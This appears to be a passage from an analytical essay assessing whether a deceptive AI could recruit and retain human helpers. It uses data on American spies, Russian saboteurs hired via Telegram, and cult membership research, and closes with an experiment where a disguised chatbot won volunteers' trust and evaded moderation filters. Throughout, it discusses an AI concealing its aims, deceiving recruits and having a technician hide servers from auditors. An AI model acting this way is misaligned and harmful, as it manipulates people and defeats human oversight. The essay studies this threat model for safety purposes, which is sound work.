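### How long 209 American spies lasted

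The best available figures on how long spies stay active come from Herbig (2017), *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947*, a study for the US Defense Department of 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offenses. Herbig groups them by the year they began. The table uses Herbig's percentages except in the last row, which recalculates the percentage with long careers, excluding people the authorities stopped before they passed anything.

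| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Intercepted before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Lasted less than one year | 20% | 13% | 21% |
| Lasted one to five years | 34% | 22% | 33% |
| Lasted five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |
| Lasted five years or more, among those who passed information | 40% | 42% | 25% |

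Careers like Montes's are the exception even in this sample. Across all three groups, 56 of the 209 people, or 27 percent, spied for five years or more. In the most recent group, almost half either never passed anything or lasted less than a year.

Herbig calls the decline in long careers heartening, but the last row shows a drop among successful spies only after 1990. In the 1980s, many young servicemen tried to sell secrets and failed, which reduced the overall share of long careers. Those who did pass information were as likely to last five years as spies in the earlier group.

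Part of that drop may come from how the study counts. The data end in 2015, so nobody who began after 2010 could have reached five years. Someone who began in 2000 and was still spying undetected in 2015 isn't in the study. Herbig notes that some spies from earlier periods came to light only after 2008, and more from the recent period may follow.

The mix of offenses also changed. About 95 percent of people in the first two groups committed classic espionage, in which someone passes controlled national security information to a foreign government, compared with 78 percent in the third. The rest include people who leaked to the press or broke export laws, and many of them had no handler to keep them working.

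Counting mainly spies who were caught leaves out the most successful ones, which makes careers look shorter than they are. It also leaves out people who handed over a few documents, lost their nerve and were never found out, which makes careers look longer. Wilder acknowledges that experts can study only spies who have been arrested, and adds that many of them had been certain they could avoid capture.

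Even perfect records of these careers wouldn't give a retention rate, because an arrest stops an agent who might have kept working for another twenty years. Intelligence services could calculate the rate from their own files, which also cover the agents who stopped turning up.

### Whether handlers create loyalty

Most of the people in Herbig's study started spying without a handler persuading them. Of the 207 whose route into spying is known, 120 volunteered, friends or relatives recruited 30, and foreign intelligence services recruited 57, or 28 percent. The true share recruited by intelligence services may be higher, because the FBI watches the embassies that volunteers are likely to approach and because a carefully recruited agent may be harder to catch.

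Many also worked without pay. In the most recent group, 68 percent were paid nothing, although that includes people the authorities stopped before they delivered anything. Money was a motive for 28 percent, and divided loyalties for 22 percent.

Recruiters also look for people who already have a motive. John Sipher, a former CIA officer quoted by Engelsberg Ideas, says that Russians mostly spied for ideological reasons, after concluding that they could not change an evil system from the inside.

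Handlers can still add to an agent's motives. James Lawler, one of the CIA's leading recruiters, told interviewers that his agents saw him as a therapist and tried to please him by looking for more secrets to steal. East German intelligence used a method resembling a romance scammer's, sending men to start romances with lonely secretaries in West German organizations. Charney and Irvin say the women often spied out of genuine affection. Because these women had not come forward with a political grievance, they are the clearest evidence here that a service can create a motive for spying.

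Handlers who write about their careers tend to emphasize empathy, but they have reason to focus on the agents who adored them. Wilder describes handlers who find ways to worsen a person's crisis before recruitment and keep exploiting the same weaknesses afterward.

Handlers seem to use an agent's existing motives more often than they create new ones. They turn a grievance or a need for money into regular work, protect the agent from discovery, and benefit from the danger of leaving. Premise 4 is right that espionage shows how such cooperation can last for years when an insider has rare access. It is weaker evidence that a skilled manipulator could choose almost any employee and keep them working.

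Intelligence services can also wait for volunteers to approach an embassy. An AI that kept its aims secret could not openly invite people to help with them, so it would have to find suitable people itself or deceive recruits about what they were joining.

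## Recruits hired online for single tasks

Since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many of the people working for its intelligence services in Europe have been strangers hired on Telegram and other apps, often through middlemen, to take photographs, spray graffiti or set fires for small payments. Premise 4 treats espionage as a matter of long relationships, which fits Montes and Ames but not these recruits. If a service can achieve its goals this way, espionage is also a precedent for doing without lasting cooperation.

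In March 2024, three people in their twenties set fire to a warehouse in east London that held humanitarian aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. Sahuquillo (2026) reports in *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* that a video of the fire went to Dylan Earl, a young man whom the Russian paramilitary group Wagner had contacted through Telegram. According to British investigators, the three who lit the fire did not know they were working for Russia. Moscow denies running such operations.

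### Why the arrangement is cheap and deniable

European governments expelled hundreds of Russian officers after the invasion of Ukraine, which left fewer people to meet recruits in person. In *Russian Sabotage in the Gig Economy Era*, Richterova, Grossfeld and colleagues (2024) compare the online recruitment that replaced these meetings to the gig economy, in which people find short jobs through an app. *A new era of Russian sabotage*, KCSI's summary of the article, explains that online recruiters can draw on a wider pool and spend little on training, so they can run more operations at a faster pace.

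Handlers can also fail with nearly everyone they approach and still find recruits. In OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024), an undercover investigation by several news outlets, the head of an Estonian security institute calls the method "trash fishing", because few people respond but the attempt costs almost nothing. Ukrainian military intelligence, which has an interest in publicizing the threat, counted more than 20 million disguised job advertisements on Discord in 2026, according to UNN's *Russia recruits agents in the EU via Telegram, WhatsApp, and Discord*. If one in 100,000 produced a recruit, that would be 200 people.

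Middlemen make it hard to prove who ordered an attack. A German security official told OCCRP that recruits often can't tell whether they are working for organized crime or a secret service. A recruit who knows only one contact, under a false name, can tell the police little after an arrest.

Recruiters may also lie about the purpose of a job. After an arson attempt on a house failed, Russian handlers offered a reward in a white supremacist Telegram group and falsely claimed that people of color lived there. This case comes from *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (February 2026), the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's update to its study with the think tank GLOBSEC.

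Many of these recruits are unwitting, though their own word is weak evidence of that, since those who knew would also have reason to deny it. Prosecutors in Lithuania and Poland accuse ten men of sending parcels that caught fire in several countries. All ten deny knowingly working for Russian intelligence, according to Adevărul's *Oamenii obișnuiți care fac treburile murdare ale Rusiei*, a Romanian account of reporting by Politico.

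Other recruits are knowing allies. ICCT identified 26 people with clear pro-Kremlin views, and all but one knew whom they were serving. Most still accepted money, often several thousand euros, perhaps that much because they were willing to carry out more serious attacks. ICCT counts Earl's group among them and says the group approached the Russians first, which doesn't quite match Sahuquillo's account. Either way, the person organizing an attack may know much more than the people who carry it out.

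### How many cases there are

ICCT counted 151 known cases linked to Russia in Europe between February 2022 and February 2026, including arson, explosives plots and vandalism. Poland had the most (31), followed by France (20). ICCT identified 172 perpetrators, about 95 percent of whom had no formal tie to Russian intelligence.

The true number of cases is probably higher. Of the 41 cases ICCT added in its update, 29 took place before its new monitoring period, and many cases become public only when an investigation ends. Germany recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone, but the ICCT data include only 15 German cases for all four years. Some of the 320 may have had nothing to do with Russia, since the police rarely find out who was responsible.

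The recruits are also more varied than the usual description suggests. In *Putin's secret terror in Germany* (Urbancik), the intelligence expert Christopher Nehring describes the typical recruit as a Russian speaker, often a young man with little education who wants easy money. Money was the most important motive in the ICCT cases, but only 25 of the 172 perpetrators were 21 or younger. The largest group was people with roots in former Soviet states, mostly in their thirties to fifties. Around half of all the perpetrators lived outside the country they attacked and left it right afterward.

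### The dispute over "disposable agents"

German authorities call these people "low-level agents" and *Wegwerf-Agenten*, or disposable agents. BKA (2025), a press release from Germany's federal police and its three intelligence services, announced a campaign with the slogan "Don't become a disposable agent!" Some researchers use the label too. RUSI's *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, which draws on an expert workshop in Warsaw, also refers to "agents for a day".

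In *Dismissing Russian Agents as 'Disposable' Misses How Espionage Works*, Riehle (2026) argues that people should stop using the term "disposable". Soviet services often started untrained recruits on simple tasks, then gave those who did well harder tasks and secret training. They expected some recruits to fail but treated all of them as if they might progress.

After the Second World War, Soviet services recruited Japanese prisoners of war and sent them home. One, Masaji Shii, found work as a linguist for US Army counterintelligence and did serious damage. Another turned out to be working for the Americans. The Soviets also recruited West Germans who were visiting East Germany, and when some stopped responding, the Soviets sent undercover officers to find them and put them back to work. They wouldn't have gone to this trouble over minor recruits if they had regarded them as disposable.

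Riehle worries that investigators who think of recruits as disposable will overlook those who are moving on to more important work. The ICCT data give some support to this concern. Recruits often began with simple, badly paid tasks and were then given more serious, better-paid ones, in some cases ending with a major arson or explosives attack.

Roman Lavrynovych, a young Ukrainian builder in London, followed the same progression. The Moscow Times' *You attacked the home of a very high ranking individual* describes how an anonymous handler had him put up posters and spray graffiti from autumn 2024, then damage vehicles. In May 2025 he set three fires in five days at targets linked to Keir Starmer, then prime minister. The handler told him only afterward that he had attacked the home of someone very important.

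The handler told Lavrynovych to leave London and get back in touch a week later. The article suggests that the handler didn't want to lose someone who had proved so compliant, and may also have been checking whether the police had caught him. The police arrested him within hours, and a court later sentenced him to seven years in prison. The trial didn't establish who the handler was, but BBC News' *Russia was behind arson attacks targeting PM, BBC reveals* (2026) traced the campaign to the Russian state and found that the handler had offered Russian citizenship for other attacks.

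The way recruiters pay is harder to reconcile with Riehle's view. Participants in the RUSI workshop said that recruits often don't receive the promised money. An 18-year-old who set fire to an IKEA store in Lithuania got a used car but not the €10,000 he had been promised. A recruiter who needs someone for only one task, and pays afterward, has a reason to withhold the money, but a handler who hoped to develop a recruit over several years would lose that person's trust by doing so. Nonpayment therefore suggests that recruiters had no further plans for at least some of these people.

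The disagreement also depends on how much a service loses when the police catch a recruit. Riehle argues that arrests waste effort when recruits are scarce, and alert the other side to Russian methods. According to RUSI's experts, even a failed attack can be useful, because it frightens people, takes up police time and shows how quickly the authorities respond. A service that only wants to cause alarm can therefore tolerate losing many more recruits than one trying to place someone in an army office.

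We can't use Soviet history to decide which view fits recent sabotage. KCSI describes Cold War saboteurs as people whom intelligence officers chose carefully and trained in person. But its evidence comes from plans for attacks in the West, and the researchers found no sign that Moscow or its allies carried them out, so we don't know how those services would have treated a saboteur after an attack.

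### What the figures on reuse show

The best evidence on whether Russia reuses people comes from *Mapping Russia’s covert low-level agent networks in Europe* (Schuurman, 2026), which describes an analysis of 145 people involved in sabotage, arson and similar acts. More than a third took part in several operations, and over a quarter worked in several countries. Schuurman concludes that these people are not merely disposable.

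*Russia's disposable agents* (Schuurman 2025), an earlier version of the study, covered 127 people and called them "easily replaced". The published article, *Russia's low-level agents*, drops "disposable" from the title and calls them "cheap and plentiful". Both versions found that Russia reused recruits quite often, but a recruit can be used repeatedly and still be easy to replace.

These figures show that some recruits do more than one job, but they don't measure how long people kept working. Lavrynovych's three fires would count as repeated activity even if he did nothing before or after those five days. The figures also don't show whether a service planned to reuse someone or simply found that person still available.

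It is also unclear whether known recruits are typical of the rest. If investigators have a 20 percent chance of identifying a recruit in each operation, someone who takes part in three operations rather than one has a 49 percent chance of entering the data. This would make reuse look more common than it is. But an early arrest can make someone whom the service hoped to use for years look like a one-time recruit. The data also omit the people who most concern Riehle, those who advance without being noticed.

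ICCT adds that about 90 percent of the perpetrators it studied acted with at least one other person, and says this contradicts the idea of a lone "single-use" agent. The figure does show that most didn't act alone, but it is weak evidence about whether any of them took another task, because an intelligence service can use a whole group just once.

### When the pool lasts but its members don't

Even if every recruit left after one job, the service could have people available whenever it needed them. Suppose it wants twenty recruits at any time. It has to find ten new ones a month if they stay for an average of two months, but only one every three months if they stay for an average of five years. A retention rate measured at six months would be very low in the first case and very high in the second, even though the service would have twenty recruits in both.

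A service can therefore keep a lasting pool of helpers even if no one person stays. Whether it can rely on this depends on how much it costs to find and test replacements, which online recruitment has made much cheaper. CNA's *Quantity Has a Quality All of Its Own* (2025) describes a wider shift in Russian intelligence toward quantity over precision, and compares it to building a system from many cheap, standard parts instead of a few expensive custom ones.

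High turnover normally makes a secret harder to keep. Recruiters reduce this problem by telling each person very little, so most former recruits can describe only their own job to the police.

Someone still has to keep finding new recruits. Schuurman found that the networks were highly hierarchical, with intelligence officers apparently working through handlers and intermediaries. Some of these relationships began long before the attacks. One of three Ukrainians who blew up a railway line in Poland in November 2025 reportedly had a longer history with Russian intelligence and had already taken part in a failed attack on a Ukrainian factory. ICCT also found that refugees from occupied parts of Ukraine had often heard from former acquaintances who now worked for Russian military intelligence.

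So a network can depend on a few lasting relationships near the top even if most of its members come and go. A human intelligence service needs officers and middlemen to recruit those members. An AI that hired people online could recruit them itself, so it might not have to keep even a middleman loyal.

### Which tasks need the same person

A changing pool of recruits works best for tasks that are simple, separate and easy to check. A recruiter can see from a photograph or a news report whether someone has put up a poster or started a fire. It also helps if targets are interchangeable. If one recruit fails to damage a warehouse, another can attack a different one a month later, and the first attempt may still have caused alarm.

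Recruits hired online are much less useful when the task requires special access. In *Einsatz und Gefährdungslage durch sogenannte Wegwerfagenten (Low Level Agenten)* (2026), a written answer to parliament, the German government expects foreign services to keep using untrained recruits because they are cheap and hard to trace, but adds that they are not suited to every task and can't achieve all of a service's goals. Reliability is another limit. Richard Moore, then head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, said in 2024 that the criminals Russia hired were not dependable or very professional, so the authorities usually caught them.

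Russian services still pursue particular people when they need them. Politico's *‘Don’t make me chase you’* (2026) describes a 21-year-old computer science student in Moscow who knew opponents of the Kremlin, many of them living abroad. Two intelligence officers detained him and told him to inform on these people or go to prison. Sixteen months later, Politico reports, they were still pressing him for information. A stranger recruited on Telegram could not have replaced him without spending years earning those people's trust.

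The technician who hides servers from auditors is in a similar position. If that person quits, the next auditor may find the servers before the AI finds a replacement. Premise 4 therefore holds for insiders like this, but espionage itself shows that a deceiver can manage with people who soon leave when almost anyone could do the errands.

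## How high-demand groups keep members, and how many leave

Premise 4 also relies on cults, which have a reputation for being almost impossible to leave. Much of that reputation comes from Jonestown, the settlement in Guyana where more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died in November 1978. *Religious Movements* (Barker, 1986) describes how adults lined up to drink cyanide in a ritual they had rehearsed. Gunmen shot several people who tried to escape.

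Jonestown was in the jungle, so leaving was physically difficult. As with the scam compounds, we can learn little from it about people who are free to go. Groups whose members could walk out are a better test of premise 4, and researchers have counted how many people left one of them.

### How many recruits stayed

Sun Myung Moon founded the Unification Church in Seoul in 1954, and by the 1970s it was attracting young, well-educated people in Europe and the United States. Members, popularly known as Moonies, lived together and worked long hours without pay, often selling flowers on the street. Many parents thought the church had brainwashed their children. Some hired "deprogrammers", who kidnapped members and held them until they renounced their faith.

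Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, studied the church with independent funding and interviewed members chosen at random from a full list of its British membership. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, Barker (2011) reports that she also followed more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. Ninety percent did not join, and most of those who did left by choice within two years.

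Other accounts of the study give more exact but conflicting figures. In one common version, 8 percent joined for more than a week and fewer than 4 percent were members two years later. Sexton (1984), in *Tuna-fishing Messiah*, a magazine review of Barker's book on the church, gives 10 percent and 4 percent. Barker's own summary is compatible with both. The church therefore gained about 80 to 100 recruits from 1,000 guests and still had about 40 of them two years later.

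An American study had much the same result. *Psychological induction into the large-group*, published by the psychiatrist Marc Galanter in 1980, followed 104 guests through a 21-day series of workshops. After the first two days 71 percent dropped out, and in the end 9 percent joined.

The sociologist James Beckford estimated that about 75 percent of the church's British recruits left within a year, a faster loss than Barker's figures imply. The two may have counted recruits differently, since someone who moved in for ten days and then went home could count as either a recruit who left or a guest who never joined.

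The pattern extends beyond one church. More than 57,000 people joined the Children of God, later called The Family, over about 25 years, but it had about 3,000 adult members at the end of that period. CREST, a British research center on security threats, describes leaving high-demand groups as frequent and normal, and notes that steady membership figures can hide high turnover.

Outsiders rarely noticed people leaving. When Barker said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 Moonies, indignant listeners called in, including the head of an anti-cult group who knew of hundreds of people who had joined. Barker and the group's head could both have been right, because most of those hundreds would have left. Barker (2018), in *The Unification Church*, adds that the church wanted to look successful and its opponents wanted it to look threatening, so neither had much reason to publicize how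 many people left.

Barker's earlier study, *Living the Divine Principle* (1978), found that roughly half of the British members had belonged for three years or more. But a count of current members can make recruits look more loyal than they are, because it gives extra weight to people who stay. Suppose 100 people join a group each year, of whom 90 leave after six months and 10 stay for ten years. At any time the group has about 45 short-term members and 100 long-term ones. Seventy of these 145 people, or nearly half, have belonged for more than three years, even though 90% of recruits leave after six months.

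### Why people left

Beckford interviewed 26 former members of the Unification Church, along with relatives and others who had dealt with the church. Most of the former members left because they were exhausted and badly fed, tired of raising money, or resentful of leaders who lived better than they did, not because they had stopped believing. Many had suppressed doubts for a long time and then left on impulse after a chance conversation, a bout of homesickness or a few hours of unusual freedom.

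Belief was widespread among those who remained. In 1979 Barker asked 425 members when they had first accepted Moon as the Messiah, and only three answered that they were still not certain. The question assumed that they had accepted him, which probably reduced the number who expressed doubt. Still, if Beckford is right, people can believe that a leader was sent by God and leave anyway because they are tired. A deceiver who convinces someone of a cause may still lose that person's help.

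Stuart Wright, another sociologist, interviewed 45 people who had chosen to leave the Unification Church, Hare Krishna or the Children of God and 45 who were still members, each for one to two hours. Those who left and those who stayed were similar in age, sex and earlier religion, so these traits don't explain who left. Wright linked leaving to contact with the outside world, romantic relationships inside the group, fading hope that the world was about to change, unmet emotional needs, and leaders who failed to live up to their own teaching.

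Romance can lead members to leave because it creates a loyalty that competes with the group and gives each partner someone to leave with. Members also leave when hope fades, because a promised reward keeps them working only until they begin to doubt that it will come. Long-time Moonies told Barker that the church had expected a dramatic change in 1967, and that several members left when nothing obvious happened.

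*Leaving Cults* (1991), a hostile review of Wright's book, objects that he found former members through advertisements on college campuses and through people they knew, while the groups provided access to current members. It also complains that he quoted replies selectively and did not report how long former members had been out. Wright's samples were small, so his comparison suggests reasons for leaving but can't show how common each one was.

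### What demanding communes had in common

The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter compared thirty American communes, most from the nineteenth century, to find what the groups that lasted did differently. She counted nine as successful, meaning they lasted at least 25 years, according to the Foundation for Intentional Community's *The Value of Community* (2017).

Kanter (1968) distinguishes three kinds of commitment in *Commitment and Social Organization*. Continuance commitment ties people to their role in the group because they have given up or invested so much that leaving would be a waste. Cohesion commitment ties them to the other members as they give up outside relationships and share work, meals and rituals. Control commitment ties them to the group's rules. A commune might build it by having members confess their faults in public and teaching them that they serve something greater than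 themselves.

The communes that lasted used more of these methods. Those that shared income, worshipped together, or abstained from sex or alcohol tended to last longer. It isn't obvious why groups that demand so much of their members should outlast those that demand less.

In the early 1990s the economist Laurence Iannaccone offered an explanation. Half-hearted members of a commune can benefit from the work and enthusiasm of the rest while doing very little themselves, and strict demands drive them away. Suppose that communal life is worth 10 to each member when everyone does their share, and 5 when half of them don't. Life elsewhere is worth 4, so the half-hearted stay. The commune then bans alcohol and outside friendships. This lowers the value of communal life by 3 for committed members and by 7 for half-hearted ones, who care more about drinking and outside friends. Half-hearted members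 can now get at most 3 by staying, so they leave. Once they have gone, communal life is worth 7 to the committed members, up from 5 before the ban.

In this example the ban changes who is in the group without making anyone more loyal, much as a handler's long-serving agents may be the ones the handler chose well. Iannaccone also thought that strict rules lead the people who stay to put more time into the group, because they have given up outside friends and pastimes.

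Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler tested a version of this idea in 2003 with records of 83 American communes from the nineteenth century. They counted the sacrifices each commune required, such as giving up certain foods, possessions or contact with outsiders. Religious communes that required more sacrifices tended to last longer, but Sosis and Bressler found no such relationship among secular communes. One possible explanation is that sacrifice strengthens commitment only when members share a belief that makes it worthwhile.

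Neither comparison randomly assigned rules to communes, so we can't be sure that strict rules made communes last longer. Unusually devoted founders might adopt strict rules and also keep a commune going for a long time, even if the rules did nothing.

A bigger problem for premise 4 is that Kanter, Sosis and Bressler measured how long communes lasted, not how long people stayed in them. A commune can survive for fifty years while most recruits leave within two, just as a pool of saboteurs can outlast its members.

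Strict demands might also screen out someone a deceiver needs. A commune can do without half-hearted members because almost anyone willing can do chores such as milking cows. But a deceiver who needs a particular technician to hide servers gains nothing from a demand that drives the technician away. Strict demands are more useful for building a movement, which needs committed followers but no one in particular.

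### The dispute over brainwashing

Critics of cults had a simpler explanation, arguing that people stayed because the groups took away their ability to choose. Many based this on 1950s research into how Chinese communists had treated prisoners. The psychologist Margaret Singer and others held that psychological pressure could take the place of physical confinement. Most sociologists who studied new religions disagreed, and thought that recruits joined and stayed because the group offered them something. Barker noted in a 1986 review that a few sociologists accepted the brainwashing account and some psychologists argued against it.

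Robbins, in *Constructing cultist mind control*, observes that a group has a weaker claim to religious freedom if it coerces people into joining and staying. Parents used the same argument to justify kidnapping their adult children.

James Richardson, a sociologist who rejected the brainwashing account, pointed out that the original research could support few conclusions. Robert Lifton, whose work on Chinese prisons the critics often cited, studied 40 people and described only 11 of them in detail. Edgar Schein's first study covered 15 American civilians. Both men studied people in captivity, and Richardson wrote that even there the methods mostly produced outward compliance, often only for a short time. The methods would probably not work better on people who were free to leave.

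Richardson also argued that many converts were already looking for a new way of life, and that the groups' small size was evidence against their having any powerful technique. The Unification Church probably never had more than 10,000 American members. He thought the brainwashing account spread because it let parents blame the group rather than their children, and let former members avoid blaming themselves.

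The last point is weak because a convenient belief can still be true. The others are much stronger, though a group that keeps its members very well could still be small because it recruits badly.

Defenders of the brainwashing account, which many of them prefer to call mind control, replied that nobody had claimed it works on everyone, and that a technique can be effective even if it fails on some people. They considered Barker's figures impressive, since almost 4 percent of workshop guests were full-time members two years later, whereas only about 1 percent of the audience at Billy Graham's Christian rallies came forward, and those people went home to their ordinary lives. But the two groups aren't closely comparable, because people who agree to a residential workshop are already more interested than most people in a stadium.

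Some defenders went further and argued that mind control is defined by the conditions a group creates, not by its results. On that definition, no number of people leaving could be evidence against mind control. The definition also leaves open how well those conditions keep people in the group, which is the only part that matters for premise 4.

Benjamin Zablocki, a sociologist who took brainwashing seriously, moved the argument from recruitment to retention. In a 1998 paper on exit costs, he quoted his colleague Stephen Kent, who regarded brainwashing as a technique for keeping members rather than getting them. On this view, a recruit may join freely, but the group then makes leaving so hard, mainly psychologically, that the person feels unable to go. The 90 percent who never joined would therefore be irrelevant to whether brainwashing occurs.

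Zablocki's version fits premise 3 because it separates the methods that win members from those that keep them. It is also easier to test, since exit costs can in principle be measured. But most of the Unification Church's recruits joined and then left within two years, which counts against it as a description of what usually happens. It could still be true of the small core who stayed.

We can't confirm this just by observing that long-term members rarely leave, because the less devoted recruits may already have gone. A researcher would have to measure recruits' commitment when they joined and then follow them for years.

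In Galanter's study, which measured people early on, the guests who eventually joined accepted the church's beliefs no more than those who dropped out late in the workshops, and felt no closer to the group. But they had weaker ties to people outside it. That suggests the church was best at keeping people who had less to go back to, although only about nine of the 104 guests joined.

Barker found that a large majority of the first cohort of children raised in the church's beliefs had left, even though they had no earlier life to return to.

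### Why members and former members give different pictures

The two sides of the dispute tended to talk to different people. Supporters of the brainwashing account relied mostly on former members, especially those who had been deprogrammed. Barker's 1986 review cites several studies in which deprogrammed members condemned their group much more strongly than people who had left by choice. Deprogrammers taught that cults brainwash their members, so a former member who came to agree with them would naturally describe their own past as brainwashing.

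Surveys of former members differ widely in the share who had been deprogrammed. In one by Flo Conway, Jim Siegelman and colleagues, 70 percent of the 426 former members had been through deprogramming, compared with 13 percent of the 301 in another survey. A sample like the first would probably make the groups look far more coercive than one like the second. Among Wright's former members, all of whom had chosen to leave, 91 percent said their participation had been entirely voluntary.

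Current members' accounts mislead in the opposite direction. Members have reasons to praise the group, and those with doubts may hide them from a researcher the leaders have let in. A sample of current members also overrepresents people who stay for years, as the example of the 145 members showed.

A sample of former members makes a group look harsher than it was for most people, but it is also made up of people the group failed to keep. A sample of current members makes the group look kinder and its hold seem stronger than it is. To combine the two samples, we would still need to know how many people belong in each. Beckford noted that from the movement's point of view most people who left simply disappeared, and those who spent a few dull weeks in a commune and went back to college had little reason to answer a researcher's advertisement.

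Barker avoided much of this by starting with everyone who came to a workshop and following them over time. The same method would work for recruited agents or money mules if anyone had a full list of them.

In a 1995 address, Barker admitted that some scholars had withheld unflattering information about the groups they studied because kidnappings and exaggerated accusations had offended them. Such omissions affect descriptions of life inside the groups more than a simple count of who was still a member after two years.

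### What does the holding

Even if most recruits leave, some stay for decades. According to fairly consistent research, those who stay live and work with other believers and have lost much of what they would need to live anywhere else.

Other members began to influence guests at the workshop. According to Sexton, hosts never left guests alone, gave them constant affection and withheld important information about the church. Some of this secrecy lasted well beyond the weekend, since 18 percent of American members said they had joined without realizing it was Moon's church. They stayed after finding out, much as some money mules keep working after they see what the work is. But that figure would not include people who left when they found out.

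This arrangement could break down easily, according to one guest's later account of a seven-day workshop in Barrytown, New York. The hosts expected guests to confide only in assigned "buddies", all of whom were long-term members. Five guests began meeting in secret late at night to smoke and share their doubts. Within two days they were openly refusing to cooperate, and as far as the guest knew, none of them joined.

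Full members found doubts just as hard to discuss. Barker noticed that they could talk to her, an outsider who lived among them, in ways they couldn't with anyone else. They regarded other outsiders as satanic, and a fellow member might feel obliged to report a doubt to the leaders. People who can't discuss their doubts with each other may each believe they are the only one who is unhappy.

Members also maintained Moon's authority among themselves, so he didn't have to win over each follower himself. Many had never met him but were sure that he knew them personally. Barker traces this partly to the stories members told each other about his early life and his suffering for the world.

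The shared belief also gave every task a purpose. Members thought a new age was close and that its arrival depended on their effort. As a result, according to Barker's 1978 study, a person who slowed down or thought too much about other things was likely to feel guilty. The belief therefore kept members working as well as keeping them in the group, which a penalty for leaving can't do on its own.

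Leaving could then mean losing everything at once. CREST describes members who have cut off their friends, handed over their savings and come to depend on the group for work and housing. Some distrust the organizations that might help them, or don't know that such organizations exist. Admitting they were wrong about the most important decision of their lives is also humiliating. Leaving can also get harder with age. *The Not-So-New Religious Movements* (Barker, 2014) describes long-standing members who had worked for little or no pay and grew old without a pension.

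CREST recommends offering members a way to leave without losing face, and notes that many find it easier to leave with another person or to go to a friend's home. Removing members by force can backfire. Barker found that members kidnapped by deprogrammers frequently went back to the church, more fanatical than before and no longer trusting their parents.

A single persuader who talks to one person could supply only part of what a group supplies.

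| What helps keep people | How a group provides it | What one persuader could do |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Everyone nearby shares the belief | Repeat the claim, or invent people who agree |
| Company | Friends, shared meals and often a spouse | Give a lot of attention, but only in conversation |
| Housing and work | A communal home and a full-time role | Send money, if it has any |
| Weak outside ties | Long hours, moves and distrust of outsiders | Ask for secrecy, with no say in whom the person meets |
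| Supervision | Members report each other's doubts | Learn only what the person reveals |
| Purpose | A mission that others are visibly working for | Tell the person that their help matters |

The gaps are largest where a group relies on other people to keep members in. Fraudsters have tried to fill them. One recruiter added a money mule who was having doubts to a WhatsApp group of supposed colleagues. Online communities around chatbot personas might fill them with real people. A persuader may also find someone who is already isolated, and Galanter's study suggests that finding such people was a large part of what the church's workshops did.

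Groups like this have become less common. According to Barker's 2014 article, members of movements that once lived communally are now more likely to live with their own families and have outside jobs. The internet also lets current and former members talk to each other without going through the leaders, something the Barrytown guests had to do in secret.

Even a persuader who could recreate a commune would have trouble using it to keep an insider. The Unification Church held people best when it took them out of their old lives. One of the first members Barker met had a good history degree from Cambridge, and she wondered how he could give up his career prospects to sell flowers. Members who gave up their careers were useful to the church because it needed fundraisers. But a technician who hides servers from auditors has to keep the job, and so keeps a salary, colleagues to talk to and a home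 outside the group's control, all of which make it easier to stop helping.

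## What AI systems have shown about holding trust and loyalty

A single persuader lacks most of what holds people in a commune. Researchers have now studied chatbots as single persuaders, but the studies measure different things. Some count how many people agree to one request. Others measure whether people are still attached to a chatbot weeks or months later, or record what users do on its behalf. A strong result on one measure is weak evidence of a strong result on another. For example, someone might install an app at a new friend's request and never write to that friend again, or talk to a companion chatbot every night for a year and refuse to send it twenty dollars.

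People's loyalty to a chatbot doesn't by itself show that the AI set out to acquire human allies for its own purposes. Someone may have instructed it to win people over, or its training may have rewarded whatever users liked.

### One request after a week

The most direct test of compliance comes from Gressel and colleagues, who also interviewed insiders from scam compounds. They told volunteers that they were studying how people form relationships online. Each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for at least 15 minutes each per day over seven days. One partner was a person and the other was a language model, but the volunteers learned this only at the end. Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks, but kept the conversations platonic.

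An ordinary chatbot would have given itself away by answering instantly in perfect paragraphs, so the researchers added software that split the model's replies into short bursts, inserted typos and delays, and kept the model offline overnight. The software also summarized each day's chat for the model and sent a light message when a conversation went quiet. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless phone app.

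Thirty-two people enrolled, and ten withdrew because of the time involved or because they lost interest. The remaining 22 trusted the model more than the human partner (p = 0.007). The volunteers sent the model 70 to 80 percent of their messages, and 46 percent installed its app, while 18 percent installed the human partner's.

In a group of 22, that is about ten people against four. Everyone received both requests, so the strength of the result depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the model's, then six people installed only the model's app and nobody installed only the human's. A split that lopsided would happen by chance 3 percent of the time. If only two of the four installed both, the split is eight to two, and the chance rises to 11 percent. The human also recommended a different kind of app, a puzzle app rather than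 the model's productivity app, so some volunteers may have found the model's more useful.

The human partners were beginners who had six hours of training and chatted as part of their regular jobs at a university. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and, in the compounds, a desperate need to succeed. The model did better than novices, but an experienced scammer might have matched it.

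Installing the app took little effort and put no money at risk. The researchers couldn't ethically ask for a real sacrifice, so we can't infer from the 46 percent how many people would have sent money or broken a rule at work. They also required daily contact, so we can't tell whether people would have kept replying by choice, as a scammer or handler needs them to.

More importantly for premise 3, the study included only one request, so it can't show how many of the people who complied would have agreed to another. The volunteers also thought they were doing a favor for a person. After the reveal, one found it hard to believe that a new friend wasn't real, but the researchers didn't test whether volunteers like this one would still have helped if they had known.

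The model tried to build trust because the researchers told it to, so the experiment is evidence of its ability, not its inclination. The experiment also shows that little prevents a model from following such an instruction. When the researchers gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the same human persona and asked whether they were AIs, none ever admitted it.

Automatic filters didn't help either. Three moderation tools flagged at most 19 percent of 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations, and every flag was a mistake, such as treating a warm joke as harassment. The conversations contained little except friendly talk. An employer who screened messages for threats or criminal language would probably miss an AI winning over an employee.

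### Attachment over weeks and months

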